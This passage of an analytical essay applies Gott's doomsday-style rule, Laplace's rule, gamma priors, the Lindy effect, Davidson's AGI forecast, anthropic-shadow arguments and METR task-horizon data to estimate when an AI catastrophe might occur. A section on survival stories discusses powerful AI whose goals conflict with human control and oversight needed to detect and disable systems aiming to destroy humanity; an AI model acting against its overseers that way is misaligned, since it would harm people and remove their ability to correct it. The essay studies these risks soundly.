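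One of Weatherson's readers replied that someone who sees both plays running, and knows which opened first, is not seeing the older play at a random moment, because the observation could not have fallen in the weeks when it ran alone. Another answered that one could then disqualify any observation by pointing to something younger that was also going on. The second reader's better explanation was that the rule depends on a particular prior, and a combination of two processes cannot have the same prior as each of them separately. If the plays are independent, the chance that both last ten more weeks is 3/4 times 1/2, or 3/8, but the rule gives 1/2 for the pair.

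Anyone who uses the rule has to decide which process gets the scale-free prior, and for AI that depends on whether the earlier years are relevant. Starting in 2022 means ignoring 200,000 years of human survival, which makes sense only if the danger is so new that surviving ice ages and plagues is no evidence about it. Starting with the species means treating a decade with advanced AI like any other decade. Starting in 1956 is harder to defend on either view, because it ignores most of human history but includes decades when no computer could have threatened humanity.

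Bousso (2015), in *It Is Easy To Predict The Future*, the Edge essay that argued against a machine takeover, proposes a restriction that might help. We may treat ourselves as typical members of a collection only if we define it by general criteria and it is not "carefully crafted to make us special". This casts doubt on using "humans living after ChatGPT's release" as the collection. But the founding of a research field and the release of its first mass-market product are both ordinary ways to date a technology, and the ten-year forecasts based on them differ by a factor of almost six.

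A satirical forum post, *The Meta-LessWrong Doomsday Argument (MLWDA) predicts long AI timelines*, shows how easily a chosen start can produce a plausible date. It quotes a calculation that the group of people who discuss doomsday arguments was 25 years old in 2018 and so had an even chance of disappearing by 2043. The post's own calculation gives 2041, and it jokingly attributes the agreement to "divine benevolence".

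Choosing a very recent start creates a further problem, because it puts the person applying the rule in the part of the lifetime where the rule does worst. Weatherson wrote when the iPhone was about three weeks old. The rule gave it an even chance of lasting no more than another three weeks, and he offered to bet that it would last longer. Anyone who applied the rule to ChatGPT in the first 35 days after its release got a 95% upper limit that has already passed. An overview of the doomsday argument in Scientific American makes the same objection about the species. Its example is an early human who works out the argument beside a campfire and underestimates our future by millennia. Such failures are part of the 5% that the rule allows for.

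### Counting researchers or births

The delta-t argument allows measures of age other than years. If most of the work on AI has happened recently, we could count the people who have ever done AI research and suppose we are at a random point in that sequence. The rule then gives a 50% chance that at least as many researchers are still to come as have worked so far.

To turn this into years we need a growth rate. Suppose the cumulative number of researchers doubles every five years. After $x$ more years it will be $2^{x/5}$ times the present number, so the chance that the period lasts that long is

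$$P(t_f \ge x) \;=\; \frac{1}{2^{x/5}} .$$

This gives a 50% chance of an end within five years and a 75% chance within ten. The 95% interval runs from 67 days to 27 years.

The formula no longer contains the age. It gives the same forecast whether AI research began in 1956 or in 1856, as long as the number of researchers now doubles every five years. The chance of an end also stays the same each year, at about 13%, just as a radioactive atom's chance of decaying stays constant. Gott's rule was supposed to apply when we know of no time scale, but this version assumes one, the doubling time. If the doubling time is ten years instead of five, all the times in the forecast double.

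The forecast also assumes that the number of new researchers each year keeps growing until the end. If that number stayed at today's level, adding as many researchers as have worked so far would take about seven years instead of five. The forecast's upper limit would change much more, from 27 years to about 280.

Alexey Turchin, who writes about risks to humanity, proposed a calculation of this kind around 2015 in a forum post, *Using the Copernican mediocrity principle to estimate the timing of AI arrival*. He wanted to predict when someone would create "strong AI", not when it would cause a catastrophe. Counting in years from 1950, he got an even chance by 2080 and a 95% chance within about 1,300 years, a result he thought few people would dispute. He then allowed for growth in the number of AI publications, which had at least doubled every five years between 1965 and 1995 and had grown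 by about 50% every five years between 1995 and 2010. From this he inferred a doubling time of five to ten years. Using five, he got an even chance of strong AI by 2020 and a 95% chance before 2035.

Turchin was encouraged that these dates agreed with other forecasts, such as Ray Kurzweil's 2029 and Vernor Vinge's 2030. But the agreement depends on which growth rate he used. At the slower and more recent rate in his data, the chance of strong AI reaches 50% in about 2024 and 95% in about 2052. Strong AI did not arrive by 2020, but this is weak evidence against his method, which gave it only a 50% chance of arriving by then.

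He said he was assuming that strong AI is possible, that research continues to grow exponentially, and that he had applied the Copernican principle correctly. He also named some flaws. Complex projects tend to take longer than planned, and AI has often proved harder than its researchers expected. He was also not an AI researcher, so he had no clear reason to treat himself as a random member of that group. He suggested trying the method on something simpler that could be checked within a year.

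One of Turchin's readers produced counts of papers that seemed to show growth already slowing. Another argued that the early field had many easy discoveries to make, so later papers contribute less. If so, a count that gives every researcher equal weight overstates how much has happened recently. A third doubted that the method works for things that don't exist yet, and asked whether we should also expect seasteading (permanent settlements at sea) by 2117. This doubt is reasonable, because the rule gives about the same date for anything people have awaited since the 1950s, however easy or hard it is. Turchin himself used the method to predict the next use of nuclear weapons in war from their last use in 1945, only five years before the start he chose for AI research.

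Counting births instead of years makes the human past look shorter, because so many of the people who ever lived were born recently. *The Doomsday Argument* uses 60 billion births so far, which gives a 95% interval of 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion more births. Recent demographic estimates are about 117 billion, which raises the interval to between 3 billion and 4.6 trillion. At the present rate of roughly 130 million births a year, those births would take between 23 and 35,000 years, and humanity has an even chance of ending within about 900 years. The chance that it ends within ten years is 1.1%, more than 200 times the chance the rule gives when we count in years.

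Converting births into years requires a population forecast. If the population levelled out at 12 billion and people lived for about 80 years, *The Doomsday Argument* calculates a 75% chance that the species ends within 1,200 years. With 117 billion past births, that period becomes about 2,300 years. If births became rare, either period could stretch to millions of years. Another forum post, *The Doomsday Argument is Reasonable and Mostly Points to Longevity*, makes the optimistic case that someone in the middle of the birth order has as many people still to come as have ever been born.

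For the two AI starts, counting births instead of years gives almost the same answer, because the number of births per year has changed fairly little since 1956. It matters only for the species start, where it raises the ten-year chance from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 90.

### Pisaturo's standard

Pisaturo (2009), in *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future*, claims to have found an objective standard for choosing what to count. He explains in a 2011 forum post, *The Doomsday Argument and Self-Sampling Assumption are wrong*, that we should count whatever unit carries a constant risk. We should count years if the risk per year is constant, and births if the risk per birth is constant. The two risks cannot both be constant while births are growing exponentially.

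His example is a species on another planet whose only serious danger is an asteroid. The chance of a hit is $q$ each year. Suppose that $N$ years will separate the last hit from the next one, and that $Y$ of them have passed. The probability of being at that point is

$$P(Y) \;=\; \frac{q\,(1-q)^{Y}(1-q)^{N-Y}\,q}{B} \;=\; \frac{q^2(1-q)^N}{B},$$

where $B$ is the probability of a gap of $N$ years. The terms multiplied together are the last hit, the $Y$ safe years since, the $N-Y$ safe years to come, and the next hit. $Y$ cancels out, so the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap, as Gott assumes.

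Now suppose the species has just built a machine that destroys asteroids, which cuts the yearly risk to a much smaller number $r$. Then

$$P(Y) \;=\; \frac{q\,(1-q)^{Y}(1-r)^{N-Y}\,r}{B},$$

and $Y$ no longer cancels. Safe years were hard to come by in the past and will be easy to come by in the future, so if the gap is long, most of it probably lies ahead.

Many people fear the opposite about AI, that the yearly risk is higher now than it used to be. The same formula applies. If, to use invented figures, the yearly risk was 0.1% until now and will be 5% from now on, and the whole gap is 100 years, then the chance that we are in the last tenth of the gap is 40%, not 10%. Gott's assumption fails in this case, and the present probably falls late in the gap.

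A reader objected to Pisaturo that the choice of reference class should depend on the probability of being a particular observer, not on the risk of extinction. The reader added that when Pisaturo varies $Y$, he also moves the date on which the species builds its asteroid destroyer. Pisaturo answered that he holds the present fixed and varies only how long ago the last asteroid struck. That seems a fair answer for asteroids, since the species might not know the date of the last strike. It helps less with AI, where we know the dates of the workshop and the chatbot but not how dangerous each year has been.

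The standard is useful for rejecting a clock. If the risk from AI rises each year, years since 1956 are the wrong unit. But to choose a better clock, we need to know what the risk is proportional to. Someone who fears that a laboratory will lose control of a system during training might count training runs, while someone who fears terrorists might count the people with access to powerful systems. These counts grow at different rates, so they give different forecasts. Anyone who knew which count spread the risk evenly would already know how the risk changes over time, and Gott offered his rule to people who don't know that. Pisaturo may be right that the standard is objective, in that facts about the risk determine the correct unit, but people disagree about those facts for AI.

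He also objects that Leslie and Bostrom take ordinary estimates of the dangers ahead, which concern future births, and put them into a formula that requires probabilities for the total number of births, past and future. Likewise, someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance in the next decade is estimating a future duration and already knows the date, so it would be a mistake to treat that 10% as a prior and then adjust it for how long AI has existed.

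### Why people are asking now

The timing of Gott's holiday had nothing to do with the politics of Berlin, but people who ask how long we have before an AI catastrophe mostly ask because AI is advancing quickly. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, begins by noting that there has been much debate about the danger since ChatGPT's release. If a technology has to reach a certain stage before many people ask the question, they are not asking at a random moment in its history.

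Monton and Kierland call this an observational selection effect and compare it to fishing with a net that lets the small fish escape. Someone who looked only at the catch might conclude that all the fish in the pond were big. Similarly, the moments when people worry about AI are not a fair sample of its history.

Gott gave two warnings in *New Scientist* about moments that are not random, and both apply here. His warning about wedding guests fits the 2022 start, because ChatGPT's release drew many people's attention to AI, so they have watched this period from its first day. His other warning, which *The Doomsday Argument* quotes, is that nobody can use the formula on the Universe, because intelligent observers appeared only long after the Big Bang and see only part of its history. That fits the 1956 start, since for decades few people asked when AI might cause a catastrophe. Turchin similarly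 admitted that the moment when he looked at AI research was not really random, because he could not have made his calculation before Gott's argument became known.

The size of the error depends on when in the period people ask about a catastrophe. With the 1956 start, 70 years have passed. If people ask only during the last tenth of the period, at most a ninth of 70 years remains, or under eight years. If they ask only during the first tenth, at least nine times 70 years remain, or 630. The rule gives an even chance of at least 70 more years only because it assumes that people are equally likely to ask at any time.

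A defender could answer that observing at a special moment doesn't undermine the argument if we can't tell whether that moment comes early or late. Monton and Kierland concluded this about a visitor who arrived for a geyser's purple phase. Weatherson argues that lacking other information isn't enough, and that we need positive information that the present moment is a random draw. Few forecasts could meet that requirement, though Gott's forecast for the Berlin Wall perhaps comes as close as any.

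AI fails even the more lenient test, because we know something about when rapid progress would occur. A catastrophe requires powerful AI, which would arrive through rapid progress. Whether we are early or late in the period therefore depends on how it ends. If a catastrophe is going to happen, the question of how much time is left will tend to come up in the years shortly before it. If people instead learn to live safely with AI for thousands of years, we are asking early in the period.

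### Competing endings

A period can end in more than one way, and Gott counted the loss of the last observer as an end. *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything* (Glanz, 2000) reports his White Sox forecast, which depended on the team still existing, because its long wait for a title could also have ended if the team had ceased to exist.

A reader of Turchin's post argued that the calculation supported a 95% chance that exponential growth in human AI research would have stopped by 2035. It might stop because researchers had succeeded, found strong AI to be impossible, moved on to something more exciting, or run out of resources. Turchin agreed, and added that a nuclear war or an engineered virus might end the research first.

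For catastrophe, Cappelen and colleagues supply a more systematic list. They analyse an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise fails, and the authors describe four ways in which this could happen. They call these survival stories, and each has different consequences for the period we are trying to time:

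| Survival story | What happens | What becomes of the dangerous period |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough | It has no clear end, since nobody may know that the barriers are permanent |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | It ends with the ban, if the ban holds |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying us | It ends when the solution becomes permanent |
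| Oversight | We reliably detect and disable systems that aim to destroy us | It continues for as long as the systems need watching |

Cappelen and colleagues see a serious difficulty with each of the four stories. So much money and talent is going into AI that progress may not stall. A ban would have to work worldwide for thousands of years, even though every country would gain by breaking it. Powerful AI systems may have goals that conflict with ours, because resources are scarce and because we plan to control these systems. Oversight has to become more reliable as the systems become more powerful. These difficulties make survival less certain, but the period could still end without a catastrophe as long as at least one of the four stories is possible.

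Their term "existential risk" means roughly what "AI catastrophe" means here. It covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of the ability to make meaningful choices. It does not cover a future in which AI governs but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Some cases are hard to classify under any definition, such as one raised in Scientific American, in which we gradually become cyborgs and no longer resemble human beings.

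Now let the period end at the first of these events: an AI catastrophe, a lasting halt to AI development, a lasting solution to the danger, or some other disaster that finishes humanity. Write $D$ for the time until an AI catastrophe, which is infinite if there never is one. A catastrophe always ends the period, so it can't happen before the period ends, and

$$P(D \le x) \;\le\; P(t_f \le x) \;=\; \frac{x}{x+t_p}.$$

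On the 1956 start, the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years is therefore at most 12.5%. The actual chance is 12.5% multiplied by the share of such endings that are catastrophes. Cappelen and colleagues suggest estimating a share of this kind by treating the four stories as layers of protection and asking how likely each is to fail if the earlier ones have failed. If every layer had an even chance of failing, catastrophe would follow in one case out of 16. If that share also applied to endings in the next ten years, the chance of a catastrophe in that time would be about 0.8%. Gott's rule gives only the 12.5%, so the share has to come from judgements about science, politics and engineering.

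The period may also never end. Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, object that Gott assumes without justification that the human race will not last forever. (In a 2005 note, Monton said he now thought Gott's argument mostly right.) The objection is stronger for AI than for the species, because people may never be finished with oversight. But the inequality still holds. If there is a 40% chance that the period never ends, and the rule holds for the other 60%, the chance of an end within ten years falls from 12.5% to 7.5%, so 12.5% is still an upper limit.

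For the same reason, the rule cannot give an upper bound on the time before a catastrophe. With a 1956 start, the period has a 97.5% chance of ending within 2,730 years, but a successful ban could end it next year, and a catastrophe might never happen. The lower bound does carry over, so if the period has a 97.5% chance of lasting at least 1.8 more years, there is at least a 97.5% chance of no AI catastrophe in that time.

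At most, then, Gott's rule gives a minimum time and a maximum probability. Both depend on the start and the clock:

| What we count | Time without a catastrophe, at 97.5% | Maximum chance within 3 years | Maximum chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of *Homo sapiens* (extinction only) | 5,100 years | 0.0015% | 0.005% |
| Human births (extinction only) | 23 years | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Years since 1956 | 1.8 years | 4% | 12.5% |
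| Years since ChatGPT | 37 days | 43% | 71% |
| AI researchers, doubling every five years | 67 days | 34% | 75% |

The species rows cover only extinction, since humanity could survive a permanent loss of control.

Some of the insiders' estimates would exceed these limits. Marcus Williams's 70% within three years is above every figure in its column. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for extinction within a decade is far above the limits in both species rows, but could fit under the other three. But neither man has much reason to change his mind, because each can reject the starting point. He could say that the danger began with the first system able to do serious harm, rather than with ChatGPT, and that such a system is very new. If it came out a month ago, the rule allows a 99% chance of catastrophe within ten years and gives 97.5% confidence of safety for less than a day.

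## What years without a catastrophe show

We can also turn an age into a forecast by treating every year without a catastrophe as evidence about an unknown hazard. Unlike Gott's rule, this approach doesn't assume that we are observing at a random moment, and its oldest version predates that rule by almost two centuries.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. The same reasoning works for a yearly danger. Let $p$ be the chance that the event happens in any one year, and suppose that $p$ never changes but is unknown. Before any evidence comes in, treat every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally probable. For a given $p$, the chance of $n$ years without the event is $(1-p)^n$, and the chance of $m$ more after that is $(1-p)^{n+m}$ divided by $(1-p)^n$. Averaging over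 all values of $p$ gives

$$P(m \text{ more safe years} \mid n \text{ safe years}) \;=\; \frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n+m}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n}\,dp} \;=\; \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

This is Laplace's *rule of succession*. If $m$ is $Y$ times $n$ and $n$ is large, the result is close to $1/(1+Y)$, which is Gott's rule. For the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop, Laplace's rule gives a 12.3% chance of an end within ten years, compared with Gott's 12.5%. For the four years since ChatGPT's release, it gives 67%, compared with Gott's 71%. Counting 48 months instead of four years closes most of that gap.

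Someone who rejects the temporal Copernican principle could therefore still get Gott's numbers by assuming a constant hazard of unknown size. But this again requires a particular prior over the hazard's size, and Laplace's is a strange one for most dangers because it gives the event an even chance of happening in the first year.

### A time scale put in by hand

A more flexible prior makes it easier to see how much that choice matters. Write $\lambda$ for the constant hazard rate, and give it a *gamma distribution*, in which the prior probability of each value is proportional to $\lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda}$. The chance of surviving $t_p$ years at hazard $\lambda$ is $e^{-\lambda t_p}$. Multiplying the two gives $\lambda^{a-1}e^{-(b+t_p)\lambda}$, which has the same form as before with $b+t_p$ in place of $b$. Averaging the chance of surviving another $x$ years over this posterior gives

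$$P(t_f \ge x \mid t_p) \;=\; \left(\frac{b+t_p}{b+t_p+x}\right)^{a}.$$

Gott's rule is the case where $a = 1$ and $b$ shrinks to zero. The prior then gives all hazards equal weight, which is equivalent to the $1/T^2$ prior on durations that underlies his rule. Other values of $a$, with $b$ still at zero, give the other scale-free priors.

The number $b$ is a length of time, and it has the same effect as $b$ extra safe years before the period began. With $a = 1$ it also has a simple meaning: someone who chooses $b = 100$ would have said at the outset that the period had an even chance of lasting 100 years. Its effect on the chance of an end within ten years is large:

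| $b$ (with $a = 1$) | 4 years survived | 70 years survived |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Gott's rule) | 71% | 12.5% |
| 1 year (Laplace's rule) | 67% | 12.3% |
| 10 years | 42% | 11% |
| 100 years | 9% | 6% |
| 1,000 years | 1% | 0.9% |

Raising $b$ from 0 to 100 years cuts the forecast after four years without a catastrophe from 71% to 9%, even though the evidence is the same. We can't use those four years to choose a value of $b$, because they barely change the estimate when $b$ is large. At $b = 100$, they lower the estimated hazard from 1 in 100 per year to 1 in 104.

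The influence of $b$ eventually fades and the hazard moves closer to Gott's, but only after the period has lasted several times as long as $b$. In the formula that Caves used for *Nature*, the hazard instead moves further from Gott's as the magazine's age increases beyond the time scale.

### The Lindy effect

The *Lindy effect* is the tendency for things that have lasted longer to have more time ahead. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it in 1982 after an anecdote about comedians' careers told at Lindy's, a New York delicatessen. Nassim Taleb later popularized it in his book *Antifragile*, which describes things such as books and technologies as ageing in reverse, because each year they survive is a sign of robustness.

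Ord (2023) finds in *The Lindy Effect* that people have used the term for incompatible claims. In Mandelbrot's version, the *average* remaining life equals the current age. This requires a hazard rate of two divided by the age, which gives a thing only a one-in-four chance of reaching twice its current age. Making the *median* remaining life equal to the age gives Gott's rule, under which the average remaining life is infinite. Taleb has also suggested a mechanism in which a thing's health drifts up and down at random until it hits zero, which gives a median remaining life of three times the age.

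Ord's main result is that the effect can appear without a thing becoming any sturdier. An atom of an unknown radioactive isotope doesn't change while we wait for it to decay. If it lasts a long time, it probably belongs to a long-lived isotope, so we expect it to last longer still. Ord calls this an evidential increase in robustness, as opposed to a causal one. Four years without an AI catastrophe could similarly lower our estimate of the danger, even if AI hasn't become any safer.

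The effect can persist even if the hazard is rising. If the hazard grows in proportion to age, but we have no idea how steeply, Ord's formula gives a one-in-four chance of lasting as long again. If the danger from AI had been growing this way since 1956, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years would be 23%, nearly twice Gott's figure, but it would still fall with each safe decade.

The effect disappears if the hazard grows exponentially, and Ord thinks such growth may explain why people don't show the effect in old age. The forecast that counted AI researchers instead of years was an example. A minimum hazard also removes the effect. Someone certain that advanced AI will always carry at least a 1% yearly risk can never lower their estimate below 1%, no matter how many safe years pass.

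### Davidson's forecast for AGI

Davidson (2021) had to choose something very like $b$ in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI. He wanted to predict the arrival of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly updates on the resources going into AI research and on whether AGI existed yet, and he asked what that person should believe about when AGI would arrive.

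Laplace's rule, applied to the 64 years of research that had failed to produce AGI by 2020, gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejected this figure because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Treating each month as a trial would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast, and because the rule starts from far too high a probability in 1956, its estimate is still too high after 64 years of failure.

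He therefore replaced the 50% with a lower *first-trial probability*, based on four comparisons. He thought the most informative comparison was with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and then adjusted for having picked fields that succeeded. He thought a 25% chance of success within a century was a conservative estimate, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1 in 300. The other comparisons, with inventions that transformed society, other technologies under development, and unsolved mathematical conjectures, gave limits or estimates of between 1 in 100 and 1 in 300. He considered all these arguments fairly weak and settled on a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure.

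Davidson's central figure of 1 in 300 corresponds to $a = 1$ and $b = 299$ years in the formula above. With it, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 20% to 4%, and the starting year matters much less. Starting in 2000, when computing power comparable to a human brain first became affordable, raises the chance from 20% to 43% under Laplace's rule, but only from 4.2% to 4.8% with Davidson's figure.

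He also tried counting research effort instead of years. Treating each 1% increase in total researcher-years as a trial raised the central estimate to 8%, because AI research was growing faster than most fields. Counting increases in the computing power used to train the largest system raised it to 15%. After weighting these approaches and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

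A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to Davidson's report, objected that AGI has no clear "first trial" and called the framework useless. The complaint about the name is fair, but Davidson doesn't need to identify a first trial. He can start from a judgement about a whole century of research, which is what people should be arguing over, and work backwards to the yearly figure.

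Counting 2021 to 2025 as five more failures lowers the calendar-year version's chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.9%. But one of Davidson's spending figures soon proved far too low. His conservative scenario assumed that the largest training run before 2036 would cost $100 million, and in 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 had cost more than that to train. In one version of the calculation, replacing $100 million with Davidson's aggressive figure of $100 billion raises the probability from 7% to 13%, although some of the extra trials this spending adds have already taken place without producing AGI.

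The bigger problem is that the isolated person learns only whether AGI exists, so no advance short of AGI can raise their estimate. Davidson acknowledged this and thought it made his near-term probabilities too high, since the best systems of 2021 were nowhere near AGI. That reason for lowering them is much weaker in 2026. He presented his 8% as a starting point for someone who has not yet looked at what AI systems can do, and it is best read that way. Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, thinks that even with all the evidence, nobody can say precisely when AI will start to transform the world.

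### A bound from 200,000 years of survival

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, apply the same kind of reasoning to humanity's survival without choosing a prior. They ask which constant extinction rates would make our survival so far very surprising. If the risk were 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about one in a million, so they consider any higher rate almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000 the chance would be one in ten, so they think the true rate is probably lower. If we count the roughly two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared, the second limit falls to 1 in 870,000.

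They checked these limits against other records. Mammal extinction rates in the fossil record are at most about 1.8 per million years for each species. Known catastrophes that might kill everyone, such as impacts by asteroids at least five kilometres across, are also rarer than the limits allow. Large volcanic eruptions are more frequent by one estimate, but most would probably not cause extinction. The worst eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

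The authors confine the result to natural risks because it holds only for dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Nuclear weapons were 17 years old during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If only one such war in 1,000 led to extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their highest limit. The authors name AGI among the technologies whose dangers we should be slow to dismiss.

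Even if we apply their method to AI, a short record excludes little. Four safe years make yearly risks above 44% look improbable by the one-in-ten standard. Seventy safe years would lower that threshold to about 3%. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade is equivalent to a yearly risk of just over 1%. It would take about 220 safe years to make that risk look improbable by the same standard.

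### Years that were not trials

Even the 70-year figure assumes that AI could have caused a catastrophe in every year since 1956. If no AI system in 1975 could have caused one, humanity was certain to survive that year's AI however dangerous later systems would be, so surviving that year doesn't change the forecast. In the gamma formula, $t_p$ should therefore count only the years in which systems capable of causing a catastrophe existed.

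Davidson could start in 1956 because he was estimating when AGI would be built, not when AI would cause a catastrophe. Researchers tried to build AGI in 1975 and failed, which is some evidence that it is hard to build. Nothing that year comparably tested whether AI would cause a catastrophe.

If capable systems don't exist yet, $t_p$ is zero. With $b$ also at zero, the formula gives a 100% chance of catastrophe within any period after such systems appear, however short. This result is absurd because Gott's rule extrapolates from a past duration, and here there isn't one. With $b$ at 100 years, the chance within ten years is 9%, but that figure comes entirely from the prior.

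Instead of using a sharp cut-off, we can give some years less weight than others. Davidson considered starting his count in 5000 BC but gave ancient years less weight because technology advanced so slowly then. The nearly 7,000 years counted as between 139 and 220 trials, depending on the measure of progress. We could weight the years since ChatGPT in the same way. If today's systems carry a hundredth of the yearly risk of the systems we are worried about, four years with them count as about two weeks.

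This weighting also assumes we know how the danger of one generation of systems relates to that of the next. Experience with weaker systems is good evidence about stronger ones if both can fail in the same ways, but it could be misleading if stronger systems can do harm in ways that weaker ones never could.

### The anthropic shadow

A different objection applies even to years of real danger. Nobody can look back and find that humanity died out, so a record without extinction might seem inevitable whether the risk was high or low. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) uses its title phrase for the disasters that we can't find in our past because they would have prevented us from existing, and argues that historical records lead us to underestimate their risk.

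The main example in "Anthropic Shadow" is a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening during a million years of human evolution, and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Out of 1,000 such histories, 500 have an eruption, and people survive in 50 of those. People also survive in all 500 histories without an eruption. Observers therefore find an eruption in 50 histories out of 550, or one in 11, when the true chance was one in two, so they underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as the chance of surviving an eruption approaches zero. "Anthropic Shadow" therefore concludes that we should have no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly wipe us out.

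Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this gets the inference backwards. The factor of 5.5 describes what survivors should expect to find if they already know that the chance is one in two. In practice we know the record and want to estimate the chance, and our survival is evidence because long survival is improbable where deadly eruptions are common.

A larger example shows both effects. Take a million violent planets, where an eruption occurs in half of all million-year periods, and a million calm ones, where it occurs in one period out of 11. On both, an eruption has a 90% chance of ending all life. After 11 periods, the expected numbers are:

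| | Violent planets | Calm planets |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Still have life | 1,400 | 391,000 |
| Still have life and show exactly one past eruption | 540 | 38,600 |

An observer who finds exactly one eruption in 11 periods is about 70 times as likely to be on a calm planet as on a violent one, because so few violent planets still have life. The observed frequency of one in 11 is therefore the right guide. Someone would wrongly conclude that they lived on a violent planet if they considered only how common such a record is among planets of each type that still have life (39% of the violent ones and 10% of the calm ones). Thomas accuses Ćirković and his colleagues of neglecting the base rate, which is how few violent planets still have life.

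He also imagines a Martian who watches the Earth from safety. A fatal eruption on Earth would not have killed her, so she can clearly treat the absence of one as evidence of a low rate. An Earthling has the same facts about eruptions, and Thomas sees no reason why knowing "I am the Earthling" should change the estimate. He admits that this step is open to dispute. Someone who accepts SSA but not SIA would favour higher rates of extinction because of the doomsday argument, not because of any gap in the geological record.

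Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also corrected for the anthropic shadow by accounting for the time it takes a species to start studying its own past. In their simplest model, the correction changed their limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two. It was small because, if extinction usually came within 1,000 years, any species that survived to become scientists would have done so very early and would see only a short past. The correction becomes large only if science needs an almost fixed length of time to appear, which they find implausible. Thomas argues that even the small correction is unnecessary, because Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treated humans' survival until they could study their past as background, when it is part of the evidence.

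Thomas's argument seems right, and the case against the shadow is even stronger for the short history of advanced AI. He compares two studies of people on a Mediterranean diet. A researcher who seeks out centenarians learns nothing from finding that none of them has had a fatal heart attack, but one who picks young people at random and sees them all reach 100 learns a great deal. Everyone who was an adult when ChatGPT came out belongs to a study of the second kind. They could have predicted in 2022 that a yearly risk of 50% would probably kill them within four years, so their survival is evidence against that figure. If an AI catastrophe instead left people alive but permanently without control of their future, they could look back and see that it had happened.

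## Time scales in AI development

Caves would allow Gott's rule only for a process in which nobody can identify a time scale. AI has several candidates, because researchers measure its progress closely and companies announce dates for what they hope to build. But a time scale matters only if it affects when the process ends. A president's term does, because the law requires him to leave office at the end of it. The speed at which AI improves is a less obvious case, because an improvement does not by itself end the process.

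### Task lengths that double

The best-known measurement comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Researchers timed skilled people on a range of tasks, then worked out how long a task, in human working time, each AI model can complete half the time. They call this the model's 50% *time horizon*. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do rather than how long the model can keep working. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of the most capable models doubled about every seven months.

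A steady doubling time is a time scale. If a quantity had no time scale, its growth would depend only on its age, and each doubling would take longer than the one before. The length of tasks that AI systems can complete has instead doubled faster in recent years. Using a revised set of tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the latest version, which adds much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

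These lengths are hard to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the public chart that preceded the November version, carried a notice that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move the date of a milestone by only a little over four months. A more serious worry is that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler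 lacked the data to check this.

The gap between the tests and ordinary work is larger. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. So on OpenAI's own work, the agents have a roughly even chance of completing tasks that would take a person a few hours, rather than a week.

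In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data of this kind to argue that the famous charts greatly overstate both what AI can do and how fast it is improving. The evidence for the first claim is good, but the second is less certain because OpenAI's staff may have given the agents different work as the models improved. The Russian technology site iXBT reports this caution in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If the new work was harder, the success rates understate the improvement.

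METR's new tests also give some support to Naam's objection, since models did worse at work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one test in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

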